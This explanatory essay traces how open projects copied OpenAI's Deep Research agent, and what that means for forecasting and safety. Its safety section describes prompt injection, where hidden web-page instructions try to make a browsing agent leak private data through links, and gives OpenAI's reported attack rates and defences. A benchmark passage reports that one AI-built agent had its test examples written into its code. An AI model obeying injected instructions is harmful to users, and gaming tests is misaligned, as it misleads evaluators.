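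| Already public | The smolagents library, the text browser and file reader, the two-agent design, the research on code actions, GAIA and its 165 published answers |
| Rented | o1, web search results |

Only the first row took about a day, so "24 hours" is the time the team needed to assemble the agent. Developing the parts took much longer. GAIA dates from 2023, and by July 2024 Hugging Face already had an agent with the same layout that scored 44% on GAIA. OpenAI had already trained o1, which was the most expensive work.

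Assembly time is the right figure, though, for predicting how soon a copy will follow a launch, because the next team can reuse the same public parts and the ones Hugging Face has added. But the figure comes from a team that had written the library and helped make the benchmark. Other people found the code harder to use. In comments on Hugging Face's announcement, several readers reported errors when they ran the code on their own machines, and some asked for instructions. One wrote that Cursor, an AI code editor, could set it up "nicely".

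### Other versions within days

Hugging Face's announcement mentions other open versions that had appeared while its team was working. The Decoder names three, from the developers dzhng and assafelovic and the company Jina AI. The assafelovic project, GPT Researcher, had been public since 2023, so it predated OpenAI's product.

A basic research agent needs little code. The version by dzhng (David Zhang) has fewer than 500 lines, according to *The Agent Deep Dive* (Jannik, 2025), and works recursively, using what it finds in one round of searching to plan the next. Hugging Face's announcement gives no benchmark scores for any of these projects, so they show that people could build such agents quickly, but not that the results were as good as OpenAI's.

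By 20 February, when Jannik's post appeared, commercial rivals also had deep research features, including Perplexity, an AI search company, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. These may not have been quick copies of OpenAI's product. Google had launched its version in December 2024, and a company like Perplexity may well have been working on one before OpenAI's livestream. Perhaps models had become good enough by early 2025 for several teams to build the same product. In that case the dates are better evidence of how close the competitors already were than of how fast they copied.

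Later use of Open Deep Research is better evidence that scaffolds spread. Princeton's team adopted it as a standard scaffold for comparing models, and Zhang and colleagues built their own agent on it. The underlying library is still in development, and *smolagents 1.25.0* was released on 14 May 2026 (Roucher, 2026).

*Cognitive Kernel-Pro* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Tencent, used smolagents as a baseline for its own research agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the baseline got 86 questions right on GAIA's validation set, or 52.10%. Princeton had got 61 right with the same model in what appears to be the same scaffold. Tencent's higher score makes it less likely that Claude simply works poorly with Hugging Face's design, and more likely that something in Princeton's setup lowered its score. Downloading a scaffold evidently doesn't guarantee the performance its makers reported.

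### What OpenAI's team said about training

OpenAI's product leads thought no scaffold could match the model they had trained. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Isa Fulford said she didn't think a program written around a language model could be as flexible as what a model learns through training. Josh Tobin said that "you get what you optimize for" is probably the "number one lesson of machine learning". Training on whole research tasks optimises a model for the result the user wants, whereas a scaffold joins models that were optimised for other things.

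Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Open Deep Research. Tobin was mainly describing agents whose developers fix the order of the steps in advance, whereas in Hugging Face's agent o1 chooses each next step, much as the model in OpenAI's agent does. But o1 wasn't trained on browsing tasks, and a better scaffold would not change that.

Fulford said hand-written logic made sense for a specific and predictable workflow, and Tobin recommended it for firm rules, such as keeping a model away from a particular database.

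Independent evidence for the value of research training is weaker than their confidence suggests. Fang and colleagues list GAIA scores for WebThinker, an open research agent with 32 billion parameters, of 44.7% before reinforcement learning and 48.5% after it. On 103 questions, that is four more correct answers, which could easily be luck. OpenAI may have gained far more from its training, since it had a stronger model and presumably more data and computation.

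### How long trained open models took

Training a research agent takes many examples. Fang and colleagues made theirs by having GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, attempt research questions in their own scaffold, up to three times each, and keeping the runs that reached the right answer. For some questions they gave GPT-4.1 hints about the intermediate results, then deleted the hints so that the trained model wouldn't depend on them. They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate the steps in these runs, about 101,000 steps across 14,800 questions.

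A scaffold and a rented model can produce training data. Other developers can use this data to copy some of a closed model's research skill without access to its parameters, though this takes much longer than copying a scaffold.

The trained model scored only 32.73% on the validation set, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 57.58% in the same scaffold. Larger open models did better, and the best that Fang and colleagues listed in August 2025 was the 72-billion-parameter version of WebShaper, at 60.1%.

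WebShaper's figure covers only the 103 validation questions that need no images or other files, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 67.36% on the full set. The subset is easier. Fang and colleagues' small model scored 43.7% on it, 11 points more than on the full set. OpenAI's agent would probably have scored higher on the subset too, which would make the gap wider than the seven points between the two figures.

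In September 2025 Alibaba released Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight model trained for this work. It has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them for each token, so it is cheap to run. Alibaba first continued the model's general training on material from agent tasks, then had it imitate successful examples, and finally applied reinforcement learning. An automatic process generated the training data. *Deep research on a dime*, an article by McConnon for IBM, reported that the model went to the top of Hugging Face's list of most downloaded models.

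An open scaffold followed OpenAI's launch by two days, and a prominent open model trained to do research followed after about seven months. These figures measure the time between releases, not development time. Alibaba may have started before February, and Fulford said OpenAI began its own work about a year before launch. Seven months could also understate the lag, because the open model was of a comparable kind but not necessarily as good as OpenAI's.

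By August 2026 an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had passed OpenAI's original score in the scaffold that Zhang and colleagues developed from Hugging Face's.

The BrowseComp results are less clear. OpenAI's agent had a large lead, but Zhang and colleagues ran their own agent with Claude Sonnet 4, not DeepSeek's newer model. On a Chinese-language version of the benchmark, their agent scored 45.9% and OpenAI's scored 42.9%, but they tested only 200 questions, too few for a three-point lead to mean much.

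In April 2025 OpenAI added a cheaper version of Deep Research based on o4-mini, and in July it gave ChatGPT's agent mode a visual browser, the feature Hugging Face had most wanted for its own agent. An open system that matches the February 2025 product has therefore matched only an older version.

### Renting the trained model

At launch, OpenAI offered the trained model only inside ChatGPT, so developers couldn't pay to use it in their own software, as Hugging Face had done with o1. The launch post did not mention an API.

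Developers asked for a Deep Research API almost at once. In the OpenAI forum thread *Deep Research API Timeline*, one person guessed "Maybe, but not right now" and another thought "never" was more likely. A third predicted plenty of open-source alternatives that would at least use OpenAI's models, which describes Open Deep Research fairly well.

In June 2025, less than five months after launching deep research, OpenAI made the deep research versions of o3 and o4-mini available through its API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*. The models can search the web, search files and connect to outside tools, according to OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*. Other teams could now build their own software around the trained models, but OpenAI still held the parameters and could set the price and terms of use.

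### AI agents that build scaffolds

If AI agents could write good scaffolds themselves, copying one might not require a skilled team. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 tasks to test whether they can. In ten, a coding agent has to build an agent from scratch, given a written description. In another ten, it adds features to an existing agent, and in the last five, it tries to raise a working agent's benchmark score.

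For each building task, the coding agent can test its work on two example cases. The researchers then freeze the result and run it on six cases the coding agent has not seen. All the finished agents in a group of tasks run on the same model, so differences in their scores come from the scaffolds. A separate model grades each run from 0 to 100 against the written requirements.

One building task asks for an agent that writes web research reports. One improvement task starts with a working agent for BrowseComp, and the score is how much of the gap between its original result and a perfect one the changes close, as a fraction.

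| Model that writes the scaffold | Average of ten building tasks | Web research agent built from nothing | BrowseComp gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.1 | 18.0 | −1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.1 | 15.3 | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 0.0 | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 18.4% |
| Qwen3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 8.5% |

Most of the agents built from scratch barely worked. Of the 270 test runs that the researchers traced, 157 failed outright, nearly all because the program crashed or ran out of time. Eleven of the building attempts finished with at least 90 points on the example cases but averaged 9.9 on the unseen ones. One of these agents had the two examples written into its code.

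Improving the BrowseComp agent went much better. Four of the five models raised its score, and three of those gains were too large to put down to chance. This task is closer to Hugging Face's sprint, since its team also started from a working design. The result suggests that publishing a scaffold helps AI builders as well as human ones, by giving the AI builders a starting point they can't yet produce reliably. The other four improvement tasks were less encouraging, and across all five the average gain was 13.1 points on the practice questions but only 1.8 on new ones.

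These results may already be out of date, because the test didn't include the strongest closed models of late 2026. Scores also vary widely between attempts. On one task that involved adding features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts under the same conditions.

In *VeRO*, a 2026 study from Scale AI, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues had coding agents improve scaffolds for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The GAIA agent started with no tools and a score of 7%. Each coding agent could edit the GAIA agent's code and test it eight times. The best setup raised the score to 26% on average over three attempts. A version that could change only prompts, tool descriptions and settings reached 11%, so most of the gain probably came from new tools and control code.

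The 26% figure may be partly luck, because the researchers picked the best version from each attempt by its score on 87 GAIA questions and had no separate test set for that benchmark.

Scaffolds are easy to copy, but one tuned for a particular model may not help another. Ursekar and colleagues ran a GAIA scaffold from a different setup with four other models. It raised GPT-4.1's score by 7 points and those of two Qwen models by 5 and 8, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 6.

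### Consequences for forecasting

A model's measured ability can rise after its release without retraining. GPT-4o scored 36.97% on GAIA's validation set in Magentic-One, then 54.88% in Open Deep Research and 61.82% in the agent that Zhang and colleagues built. A forecaster who took the first score as GPT-4o's limit would have underestimated it by about 25 points.

Some of that rise may not come from better scaffolds, since OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times and more GAIA answers have leaked onto the web since 2024. The gains also tend to shrink as scaffolds improve. Ursekar and colleagues found a largest improvement of 11.5 points for a simple GAIA agent and 6.9 for a more sophisticated one. A first test with a good scaffold should therefore leave less room for unexpected gains later.

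In its system card, OpenAI called its tests for dangerous abilities a lower bound, partly because "different forms of scaffolding could elicit behaviors beyond what we observed". OpenAI had used custom scaffolds in those tests, so the lower bound may have been fairly close to the model's real ability at the time. But OpenAI couldn't test scaffolds that nobody had written yet, and a company that has released a model's weights can't take them back if a later scaffold makes the model more dangerous.

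### Consequences for safety

Keeping a scaffold secret probably delays outsiders only briefly. OpenAI published few details of its scaffold, and outsiders had working substitutes within two days. Those substitutes were worse, however, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much its scaffold would have improved them. Web research is also an easy case, because the tools for it were already public. A scaffold for specialised laboratory work might depend on knowledge that few people have, so keeping it secret could delay outsiders for longer. OpenAI also restricted access to its trained model, which delayed outsiders for months.

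Safeguards are a separate problem, because a copy doesn't automatically include them. OpenAI built some of its protections into the product around the model:

- a blocklist that helps protect personal information
- a rule that stops the agent from opening or constructing arbitrary web addresses, so that a malicious page can't trick it into sending private data out in a link
- a Python tool with no internet access

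Open Deep Research did not inherit any of these. Its search agent can open any address the model supplies, and users decide whether to run the manager's programs in isolation.

Other protections are in the model itself. OpenAI trained Deep Research to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages (prompt injection). Before OpenAI added its protections, these attacks succeeded in 1.5% to 4% of text tests, depending on the type, and in up to 18.5% of tests that involved images. Afterwards, the highest rates were 0.5% for text and 2.6% for images. Hugging Face's agent had whatever safety training o1 had received, but not the new training for browsing. Because the agent used o1 through OpenAI's service, OpenAI could still cut off an abusive user, which nobody could do if the agent used an open-weight model on the user's own machine.

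Some of OpenAI's reassurance also rested on limits that copies don't share. In the system card, OpenAI called Deep Research ill-suited to mass persuasion campaigns because it was slow, needed a lot of computation and allowed few queries. Gulati ran Open Deep Research with o3-mini on a short factual question in under three minutes for about 6 cents. The comparison is rough because a persuasive report takes much more work, and OpenAI noted that propagandists would probably prefer cheaper and faster models anyway. Still, a risk assessment that relies on a product being slow and expensive should be revisited once other people can build cheaper versions.
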